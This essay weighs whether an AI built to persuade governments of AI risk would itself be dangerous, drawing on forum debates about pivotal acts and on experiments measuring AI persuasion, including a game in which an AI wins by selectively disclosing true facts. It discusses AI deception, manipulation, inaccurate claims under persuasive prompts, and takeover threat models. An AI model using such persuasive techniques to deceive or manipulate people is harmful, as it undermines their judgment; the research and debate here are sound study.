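# Whether building an effective AI persuader requires dangerous capabilities

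## The proposal for an AI persuader and the objection to it

An AI persuader is an AI system built or used to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. A chatbot that argues for a candidate would count, and so would one that talks a smoker into quitting. Some people who think that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity have proposed using a limited AI, too weak to be a threat itself, to convince the public and governments that the danger is real, so that they restrain AI development before anyone builds something worse. The objection is that an AI good enough at this job would need a deep model of human minds, and that deceiving and manipulating people takes the same kind of model. On that view, any AI capable enough to do the persuading would also be dangerous.

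### Weak pivotal acts

The proposal comes out of a debate about how a world with several AI developers could become safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), posted on the forum LessWrong, is a long numbered list of reasons for pessimism. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. He fears that such a system will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend.

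Yudkowsky argues that it would not help much if one careful developer solved this for its own system, because the chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. He expects that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. The careful developer must therefore use its AI for a single very large act that stops everyone else, which Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the graphics chips on which developers train AI. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power that the real act would need. An AI able to find and destroy every GPU on Earth (with nanomachines, in his telling) could also kill everyone.

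This is why people have looked for a weak pivotal act, a single action that ends the period of acute AI risk, carried out with an AI too weak to be dangerous if misaligned. Yudkowsky sets three conditions. The AI must be "passively safe", meaning that it lacks the ability to do serious harm, whatever its goals. The act must be strong enough that no other AGI destroys the world a year later. And it must be something people cannot already do, since otherwise there would be no reason to wait for the AI. He thinks that nothing meets all three. People who cannot stop their rivals now would need a system that can do what they could not work out for themselves, and he does not believe that such a system would be weak enough to be safe.

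Persuasion is still a natural candidate for a pivotal act because it needs no nanomachines or army. Governments can already pass laws, inspect premises and close companies down, so they would only have to want to. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, another forum post, argues for going through governments. The leading labs do not appear to be planning a pivotal act, so aligning one AGI would not reduce the risk, and global regulation of hardware and data is needed instead. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* looks at the dynamics between labs and militaries. It argues that many institutions could bring about the same result together through a pivotal process, and considers this safer than a single lab planning to do it alone, though it grants that this involves "a ton of coordination problems". If political will is what is missing, using an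 AI to produce it starts to look like the least violent pivotal act available.

*AGI Ruin* briefly dismisses a mild version of the idea. Yudkowsky writes that having GPT-4 (then unreleased) post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter "will be cool", but will not stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later. Part of the reason is that he would need governments to do so much. He argues that even if all the powerful actors refrain from building AGI, they only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide.

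### The exchange of 2022

One commenter on the post disputed this, saying there seemed to be "tons of weak pivotal acts". The commenter suggested, for example, that narrow AI (a system good at one kind of task) or an AGI barely above human level could help the leading AI powers coordinate a global emergency response through regulation.

The reply began, "I could coordinate world superpowers if they wanted to coordinate." Its writer argued that coordinating them is not an intelligence problem unless the solution is mind control, in which case the act is no longer weak because it requires an AGI "powerful enough to kill you if misaligned". The writer is almost certainly Yudkowsky, since in the next comment Ivan Vendrov measures the persuasion required in units of "one Eliezer".

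Yudkowsky's reply distinguishes between two things an AI might supply: plans and the desire to act. He considers plans, such as a workable treaty or a way to verify it, unnecessary because people can draft treaties themselves, and they are useful only to governments that already want to act. He considers supplying the desire to act mind control. He leaves out the options between giving information to governments that want to act and controlling those that don't, and Vendrov's answer is among these options.

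Vendrov wrote that mind control is "too extreme", and that persuasion stronger than one Eliezer's but well short of mind control could get the superpowers to coordinate. People were already building narrow AI that generates arguments tailored to specific individuals, and Vendrov thought a substantially superhuman but still narrow version would very likely exist within five years (by mid-2027). Such a system could carry out several kinds of weak pivotal act without having to manipulate anyone. Vendrov thought that a public demonstration alone would give governments a good reason to coordinate, similar to those behind various weapons treaties.

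That last suggestion would use the AI for a demonstration, so nobody would have to believe its arguments about AI risk. Officials would watch it change minds on some other subject and draw their own conclusions from what they saw, much as they might after a weapons test. The system could stay in a laboratory with a few volunteers. This only partly answers the objection, because somebody would still have to build the strong persuader.

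In the same thread, Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who posts as Vika, wanted a different kind of demonstration. She thought that coordinating not to build AGI would be difficult but feasible, at least among Western labs and especially after a "warning shot". A lab that had decided not to build AGI could convince the others with compelling demonstrations of AI misbehaviour, and governments could then audit any project that used more than a certain amount of computing power. This plan would not require an AI persuader. When Yudkowsky asked what weak pivotal act anyone could perform safely, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, answered with safety research, regulatory bodies and monitoring systems.

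Sceptics of this approach point to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Despite frightening demonstrations and many ideas for regulation, the world has not banned this work. The sceptics add that it should have been an easier case than AI, because people know what a plague looks like and there is no huge economic incentive to make one. If they are right, showing governments a danger is not enough to make them act, and there is again pressure to find something stronger than a demonstration.

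### Terms

The exchange conflates several different things. Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, by fair or unfair means. If a chatbot's accurate summary of accident reports leads a legislator to vote for an inspection law, the chatbot has persuaded the legislator.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it. A chatbot that waits until a minister is exhausted and frightened before pressing for a signature is manipulating the minister, even if everything it says is true.

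Deception is causing someone to believe something that the speaker thinks is false. For example, a chatbot deceives a senator if it reports that a rival power has signed a treaty when its own records show that the power refused. An honest mistake is not deception, even if it misleads someone. Deception is often a means of manipulation, but manipulation is also possible without it, as in the example of the tired minister.

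Capability is what a system can do, while propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email and yet never write one in ordinary use. The definition of a weak pivotal act concerns only capability, because the system has to be harmless even if misaligned. Evidence that a strong persuader behaves honestly therefore does not show that it is weak, though it might still make the system worth using. Yudkowsky compares a powerful system that has been successfully designed not to kill anyone to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as people actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down. Someone who trusts people to maintain those properties could accept an AI persuader, but could no longer claim that it is safe because it is weak.

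Much of the argument depends on the persuader's model of the listener, which is whatever it uses to predict how a given person will respond to a given message. This model can be very simple, such as a table recording which advertisement worked on which age group, or it can represent in detail what a particular person believes, fears and wants, and how a change in one of these would affect the others.

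### The objection in four premises

In the thread the objection takes up two sentences. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. The task needs persuasion well beyond what people can do.
2. Persuasion that strong needs a deep model of the listener.
3. The same model equips a system to deceive and manipulate.
4. A system so equipped is dangerous.

It follows from these premises that any AI able to do the task is dangerous, so persuading governments is not a weak pivotal act. The argument needs every premise, so a critic can defeat it by refuting one. That would leave open whether an AI persuader would be safe.

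Premise 1 is about superhuman persuasion, meaning persuasion clearly stronger than that of the best human persuaders. The post *levels of superpersuasion* puts the ordinary human level at about that of a friend or relative who badly wants to get their way, or of a local dealership's top car salesman. It also observes that people generally fail to talk their way out of prison, even though prison security is imperfect. If governments are as determined not to halt AI as guards are to keep the gate shut, human skill will not be enough. Yudkowsky's own record suggests the same. In 2022, by his count twenty-one years after he took up the problem, he did not think the world was on course to solve it.

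Evidence that governments or companies can be moved by less would refute this premise. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) questions whether coordination is as difficult as people suppose. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are among those who say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk yet seem to be succumbing to the arms race, and Grace asks what prevents them from discussing it and deciding together. If little does, a few good conversations may be enough. An AI system might also succeed through scale. Even if it were no better than a skilled human in any one conversation, it could hold millions of them at once, each fitted to the listener, and many small effects might add up to what no human campaign could achieve. Experiments have since measured how far AI systems shift opinions, so the combined effect can partly be calculated.

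To refute premise 2, a critic would need an example of a system that persuades at the required strength while knowing little about the mind it is addressing. Such a system might rely on many relevant facts, or try thousands of messages and keep those that work. The natural test is to remove the persuader's information about the listener, or its ability to reason about mental states, and measure how much less persuasive it becomes. The words "that strong" in the premise limit what this test can settle, because a simple model of the listener might be enough to match a good human canvasser but not to win over a hostile government.

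A general argument in *AGI Ruin* supports premise 3. Yudkowsky writes that the algorithms that best solve the problems we want solved readily generalize to problems we would rather leave unsolved, just as nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. Knowing which true statement will reassure a worried voter seems very close to knowing which false one will. The premise would fail if a system could in practice be excellent at explaining but poor at misleading. That could happen if deception takes further skills, such as keeping a false story consistent over weeks of questions, or if developers found a way to remove the harmful use and leave the helpful one. The premise would also lose force if deceiving people turned out to need hardly any model of the listener. Ordinary chatbots could then already do it, and building a deep model for the sake of persuasion would add less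 to the danger than the objection supposes.

Premise 4 is the step from an ability to a catastrophe. Yudkowsky thinks a system must be aligned at the first attempt if it is "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery" and has any two-way channel to people. An AI persuader has such a channel by design. David Krueger replied to the general claim that no weak pivotal acts exist by arguing that vastly superhuman capabilities might be available without great risk if developers control and contain them well enough. That reply is awkward to make about a persuader, because one sealed off from the public can take part in a demonstration but cannot run a campaign.

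The more promising objection to premise 4 is that people adapt. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's argument that the market for power is mostly efficient and that humans, unlike software, adapt to new exploits and even to strange events that nobody has explained. If that is right, a persuasive AI could do a lot of local harm without ever taking over anything. The post replies that a superintelligent AI could choose one or more human proxies and help them take over a nation, matching what powerful historical figures have achieved. AI developers have since disagreed about whether mass persuasion is that kind of danger at all, and OpenAI stopped tracking it as one in April 2025.

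The proposal is harder to defend than a list of separate premises suggests, because rejecting either premise 1 or premise 4 makes it harder to reject the other. Suppose someone rejects premise 1 because slightly better than human persuasion would be enough to change what governments do. The same slight advantage would then be enough for a misaligned system, or for a person with bad aims and access to a good one, which is a reason to accept premise 4. Someone who rejects premise 4 because societies resist persuasion has to explain why they would not also resist the warning. To avoid both problems, a defender needs some difference between the cases, for instance that a true warning backed by checkable evidence persuades people more easily than a false one does.

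## How persuasive AI systems are and what makes them so

According to Premise 1, moving governments takes persuasion well beyond human ability. Nobody has tested this on a government, but many experiments have measured how much AI systems change ordinary people's minds, and some have compared them with human persuaders. Early results were unimpressive. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on its safety tests of that model, spoken conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with another person did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between messages by language models and messages by people, though results varied widely between studies. Newer models in live conversation have done much better.

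### The largest experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, explained the rating in writing, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right, and the experiments produced about 91,000 persuasive conversations. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges, or about nine minutes.

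The effect of a conversation is the difference in average final rating between people who had one and a control group who did not. This effect averaged 9.4 points across all conditions and 11.8 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Reading a 200-word AI-written message moved people by 6 or 7 points, so conversations moved them roughly 50% more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

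The team also varied several features of the persuader separately.

| Change to the persuader | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A later GPT-4o of the same size, with different post-training | 3.50 |
| A reward model that picks the best reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A reward model that picks the best reply (companies' models) | 0.63 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
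| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but by less than many people had feared. The team estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.19 points, less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Those versions differed in post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text.

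The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger system. The result supports the proposal for a weak AI persuader, since a model that can run on a laptop is unlikely to be able to disempower humanity. But the reward model also models the listener, because it predicts how a person will respond to a message. It outputs only a score, and the experiment does not show how much information about the listener's beliefs or motives it uses to compute that score.

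The team tried eight prompting strategies, including a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The prompt to use facts and evidence worked best. Two others required close attention to the listener: deep canvassing, which draws out the person's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which ties the argument to the person's own values. Both worked less well than the plain instruction. This is some evidence against premise 2, though a model may be bad at a technique that would work if used more skillfully.

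### Information density and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues explain much of this by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. "Rents in Leeds rose by 8% last year" counts as a claim whether or not it is true, while "everyone deserves a decent home" does not. The AI was more persuasive under prompts that produced more claims, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other prompts. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models.

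The reward model fits this account less well. In the open models, it added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would raise persuasion by about a third of a point, but persuasion rose by 2.32 points, so something else about the chosen replies must have mattered too. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that the effect of facts was less general than it had seemed. The same prompt had no overall benefit across four newer models. It made Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly more persuasive, but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, measured as the rise in the share of people taking the AI's side.

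Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% as more accurate than not. But the prompt to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The later GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the earlier one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. In the 500 conversations that the team expected to be most persuasive, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points (26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start), and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

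The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasiveness once the total number of claims was taken into account. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model asked for many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, someone building an honest AI persuader could remove the falsehoods without losing much persuasiveness, provided there were enough true claims to replace them.

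The case for the proposal also requires true warnings to persuade more easily than false ones, since otherwise the same system would work just as well for someone spreading false warnings. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no relation between the share of false claims in a conversation and the listener's sense that the other party had lied or made things up. They also found that true and false claims were linked about equally strongly to persuasion. However, the listeners were reacting within minutes and had little chance to look anything up. A ministry with expert staff could check the claims, so truth may matter more there.

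### Tailoring messages to the listener

Tailoring arguments to individuals mattered little in the largest experiment, although Vendrov had expected in 2022 that superhuman persuasion would grow out of narrow AI that does this. Some of the experiment's models received the participant's starting rating and written reasons for it, and the team trained others on conversations that came with details such as age, education and party. Together these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, or about 5%, and none added more than a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that messages fitted to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

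A well-known experiment seemed to find the opposite. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of producing more agreement with its side than a human opponent without it. That corresponds to odds of 1.81 to 1, so the informed GPT-4 would be more persuasive about 64% of the time, leaving ties aside. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could have been chance. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

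The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it combines the benefit of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The original article reported a significant difference between those two conditions, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds with the data, with a range from slightly negative to 127.6%. The experiment therefore can't establish that personal data helped GPT-4, but it doesn't rule out a large benefit.

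Tailoring might also have mattered more in those debates because GPT-4 was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage. That left no room for dozens of facts, so choosing the right argument for the person would have counted for more. In the larger experiment, the models could write at length and learn what participants cared about from their replies, so demographic details may have added little.

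For premise 2, this suggests that a persuader without personal data can keep about 95% of its effect. It does not suggest that the persuader needs no understanding of people, because it can still use the conversation and what it learned in training about how people think. Isolating the role of reasoning about someone's mental states takes a different kind of experiment.

### Training a small model to persuade

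Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, gave every model a profile of each reader, but still found that GPT-4 was no more persuasive than neutral text. They mainly studied training, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose tendency to refuse requests had already been reduced. They first trained it on conspiracy websites until it would comply with requests to persuade. They then used supervised training, in which the model learned to reproduce examples of persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization, in which the model learned from pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had changed more minds.

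The 835 American participants each read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, and rated their agreement before and after. The model with supervised training on persuasive text moved opinions by 0.178 on the rating scale, compared with 0.103 for the model with only the conspiracy training. The standardized difference was d = 0.30, or three tenths of the typical spread between participants. Preference optimization raised the supervised model's shift to 0.185, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4's texts moved opinions by 0.055 and the neutral texts by 0.056.

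These results run against the larger experiment, where supervised training did almost nothing and a different way of learning from success, the reward model, worked well. The baselines probably explain some of this. A model fresh from conspiracy websites has a lot to learn about arguing, whereas the earlier team started with models that already held competent conversations. The preference pairs also came from the same collection of arguments as the supervised training, so they offered little that was new, while the earlier reward model drew on tens of thousands of actual conversations. (Neither team used reinforcement learning, which would reward a model directly for changing minds.)

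The GPT-4 result is harder to reconcile with the 6-point effect of a short GPT-4o message in the UK. Dalmiere and colleagues used an older model and static texts, did not preregister their study, and found that the effect of training depended on readers' initial positions. I would give the larger UK experiment more weight in judging how strong AI persuasion is. Both studies found that the right training can make a small, cheap model noticeably more persuasive.

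### AI against skilled persuaders

To compare AI systems with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in 2025 and 2026 with 6,923 listeners. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to supply information.

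The AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 7.2 for the tournament's best, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. The AI systems also won over 48% of the listeners who started out opposed, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. After two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, 43 returning debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

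Limiting the AI to human-length replies at human speed closed the gap between it and the coached debaters. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the restriction, the AI's claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did exactly as well as the debaters. Because the restriction cut words as well as claims, it can't show that the drop in claims alone made the AI less persuasive, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

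The effects had mostly faded when the team contacted the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero.

### Whether persuasion has a low skill ceiling

Some sceptics think persuasive skill can't improve much further. Skill makes more difference in some fields than in others. Any careful player can force a draw at tic-tac-toe, while a handful of chess players can beat everybody else. Skill tends to matter most where the rules are fixed and success is easy to measure, but people are unpredictable and resist when they sense that someone is trying to influence them. The sceptics point out that great politicians seldom repeat their success in a different country or period, and that good salespeople owe much of their success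 to finding willing customers and making many calls. Persuasion, unlike mathematics, has also mattered to human survival for a very long time, so people may already be fairly close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

The contest with experts supports part of this. Individuals within each human group differed very little, and none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's. Coached champions scored only 5 points higher than random members of the public. The AI merely tied with the champions when held to their speed, as one would expect if there is a limit to how persuasive 50 words can be, whoever writes them.

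Writing more gets around that limit, but with diminishing returns, because persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 to 37 claims was associated with a gain of about 4 points. If the pattern continued, gaining another 4 would take over a hundred claims in a 15-minute conversation, which few people could follow.

The argument is less convincing about individuals than about crowds. A politician has to give everyone the same speech, but an AI could talk to each person privately, over months, with access to much of what they have ever written online. Biographies of Lyndon Johnson, who was famous for persuading senators one at a time, suggest that personal persuasion can achieve more than these averages imply. All the experiments described here involve brief encounters between strangers, so they show a low limit only for short text chats, not for persuasion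 in general.

### From opinions to actions and votes

A campaign to restrain AI would need people to act, not just change their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their own names and email addresses. In two experiments, conversations raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The prompt to use facts, which worked well for changing opinions, produced the fewest signatures of the eight prompts, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

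An election in Wisconsin gives an idea of what such effects might amount to in votes. Before the state's Supreme Court election in April 2026, two organizations used a chatbot to text undecided voters in support of the liberal candidate. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 replied. This was not an experiment, so the actual effect is unknown. Suppose, though, that each conversation worked as well as those that Chen and colleagues tested on immigration, where AI raised support for a policy by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Then the chatbot gained

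10,000 × 0.203 = 2,030 votes,

or 0.18% of the people it texted.

Even that is probably too high, because voters know more about which party they prefer than about most policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. If a point meant one extra vote per hundred conversations, the Wisconsin chatbot would have gained 390 votes.

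The reply rate matters more than which effect size is assumed. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* puts typical replies to campaign texts at about 5% to 10%. At 10%, the larger effect would yield about 22,000 votes, a gain of two percentage points among the people texted and enough to decide a close race. If the conversations had taken place ten months earlier and their effect had faded as it did in the contest with experts, only about 3,300 of those votes would be left. A campaign could talk to people repeatedly, but nobody yet knows whether the effects would add up.

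Experiments outside paid surveys would help show how persuasive AI systems are. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes one around Brazil's October 2026 elections that randomly assigns AI conversations on WhatsApp to people who distrust the electoral system.

### Officials and governments

By the definition used here, current AI systems are already superhuman persuaders in short text conversations, at least compared with the experts researchers have recruited. But they fall far short of the mind control that Yudkowsky thought coordinating the superpowers would require. Premise 1 is false if an effect of 14 points that shrinks to 2 is enough to persuade governments. Otherwise, the task requires something that these experiments have not found.

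None of these studies tested persuasion on officials, who differ from survey participants in ways that mostly make them harder to persuade. They often know the subject, have heard the other side from lobbyists, and must defend their decisions in public. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0). Officials are also unlikely to spend fourteen minutes reading a stranger's messages, although some may already go to chatbots for advice on their own initiative.

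Convincing people that AI is dangerous may not be enough to make them act. Grace observed that several heads of AI companies already say the danger is huge and keep racing. A minister can also accept every claim about AI risk and still refuse to act while a rival country continues developing AI. More facts would do little to change that decision. The petition experiments give independent reason to doubt that agreement leads to action.

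The indirect route, through the public, looks more promising. Many governments respond to voters, and AI seems able to get people who already sympathize with a cause to sign petitions for it. A campaign against dangerous AI might therefore achieve more by mobilizing people who are already worried than by trying to persuade everyone else, and today's models may be good enough for that. But the campaign's opponents could use the same models, and the companies that supply them, including some the campaign wants to restrain, could decide which positions the models can be used to argue for.

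A campaign can rely on average effects because it doesn't matter which voters it wins. A treaty depends on a few particular people, and an average effect over thousands of strangers is weak evidence of whether any one of those few would change position. The finding that tailoring adds almost nothing is also about average effects. A head of government might be holding out because of a coalition partner, a promise to an ally or a fear of looking weak, and a persuader that didn't know which would have trouble finding anything useful to say.

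## Whether persuasion needs a model of the listener's mind

People work out why someone is reluctant by using theory of mind, the ability to understand behavior in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states. Premise 2 is that very strong persuasion needs a deep model of the listener. But there are several kinds of theory of mind, and a shallow kind might be enough.

### Kinds of theory of mind

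Associative theory of mind predicts behavior from cues. For example, a waiter may notice that customers who keep looking at their watches soon ask for the bill. The waiter can then bring it early without any idea what they are thinking.

Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as the causes of what people do. For example, a customer looks at their watch because they believe the last train leaves at nine and want to catch it. Someone who understands this can predict that news of a delay would make the customer relax, even without having seen that happen.

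Planning theory of mind means using a causal understanding of someone's mental states to plan how to change them in conversation. A waiter who wanted to sell a dessert could ask why a customer was in a hurry, learn that the customer had a train to catch, and mention that the train was running late.

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief test. In the usual version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. The test-taker has to predict where Sally will look for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a simple rule gives the right answer: people look for things where they last saw them. Applying this rule doesn't require reasoning about beliefs, so passing the test is evidence only of associative theory of mind. The test-taker also just observes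 Sally and never has to change what she thinks. Language models do well on written versions of the test, but several researchers have found that slight changes to the story make them fail, as one would expect if they had learned how such stories usually go.

When a model changes someone's mind in a free conversation, ordinary persuasion experiments can't show whether it understood the listener or just recited stock arguments and piled up facts. Moore and colleagues therefore designed a game, MindGames, that a persuader can win reliably only by finding out what the other player knows and wants.

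### The game

A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, A, B and C, in a text chat. In one scenario the proposals are policies on language models, and each may raise, lower or leave unchanged the models' safety, the speed of their development and the public's trust in them. The persuader knows all nine facts, three about each proposal, and wants the target to choose A. The target knows only five of them and has its own likes and dislikes.

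The following numbers fit Moore and colleagues' example. Suppose the target likes all three attributes, so a proposal scores +1 for each one it raises and −1 for each one it lowers. At the start, the target knows that C speeds up development, and it knows four other facts, all about things that will stay the same. It does not know that A also speeds up development, that C reduces safety, or that B speeds up development and increases trust.

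| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five facts it starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Those, and that A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie it keeps its earlier choice) |
| Those, and that C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by disclosing one fact in favor of A and one against C while saying nothing about B. Disclosing only what favors A produces a tie, and telling the target everything leads it to choose B.

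Everything the winning persuader says is true, and the target ends up with something it likes better than C. But the target also comes to believe that A is the best of the three, when B would suit it better. A persuader that knows the target's values knows that this belief is false, so by the definition used here, it has deceived the target. If it knew nothing of the target's values, the same two statements would not be deception, because it would have no opinion about which proposal suited the target best.

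With three proposals to choose from, luck might seem to give the persuader a one-in-three chance. The actual figure is much lower. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two (the ones in favor of B) spoil the result, and five make no difference. A persuader that discloses *n* facts at random, possibly repeating itself, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of never picking a spoiler, and the bracketed term is the chance that, if so, the picks include both necessary facts. The result peaks at 7.5%, when *n* is 6. Moore and colleagues used a more generous chance baseline of 10% in their first experiment and 7.5% afterwards.

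The game had two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, so it could win with one well-chosen message. In the hidden condition, it had to learn this by asking the target.

### Persuading a rational bot

The first target was a program that always chose the best proposal according to its assigned values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but gave no other information, and flattery or rhetoric had no effect on it. The AI persuader was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. For the human results, the team reused games that 124 people had played in their earlier study.

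With the target's mind hidden, o3 won 6% of its games, no better than chance, while the humans won 29%. With the target's mind revealed, o3 won 65% and the humans 22%. Some people won every game and others won none. Seeing the target's mind did not help the humans, which suggests that the hard part for them was working out which facts to disclose.

In hidden games, o3 asked fewer questions than humans about what the target knew or wanted (an average of 4.7, against 6.1) and disclosed more facts (5.3, against 2.5), though winning requires only two. By the formula above, someone who disclosed five facts at random would win about 7% of the time, so o3's questions seem not to have helped it. In one game, it spent three messages praising A for speeding up development and increasing public trust before asking how the target felt about either. The target disliked both. o3 then claimed that A's effect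 on safety was about three times as large as its other effects, but the game doesn't assign sizes to effects, and the claim had no effect on the bot.

An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern with o1-preview, an older OpenAI reasoning model. o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games but trailed the humans by 11 percentage points in the hidden ones. The humans' success rate rose from zero after one message to 29% after eight, as they learned more about the target, while the language models did about as well with one message as with eight.

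### Persuading people

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with human targets. In one experiment, the targets role-played people with assigned values and received a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those values. In another, the targets chose according to their own values, which the team had surveyed beforehand.

| Target | Target's mind | o3 won | Human persuaders won |
|---|---|---|---|
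| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

When the targets were people, o3 matched the human persuaders if the target's mind was hidden (its small leads there could be due to chance) and beat them if it was revealed. In the hidden role-play games, it still asked few questions (0.4 per game) and disclosed more than four facts. The team also worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after reading the same conversations. o3 persuaded 51% of the people, but the facts it gave them would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time.

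Part of the explanation is that people are more obliging than the bot. When two proposals are equally good, the bot sticks with its first choice, but a person may switch to please the other player. In the example above, a person could reasonably move to A after hearing only that it speeds up development. People also say what they care about without being asked. Judged by their assigned values, 19% of the role-play targets' choices were better than the bot's would have been and practically none were worse, so the targets were not simply making mistakes.

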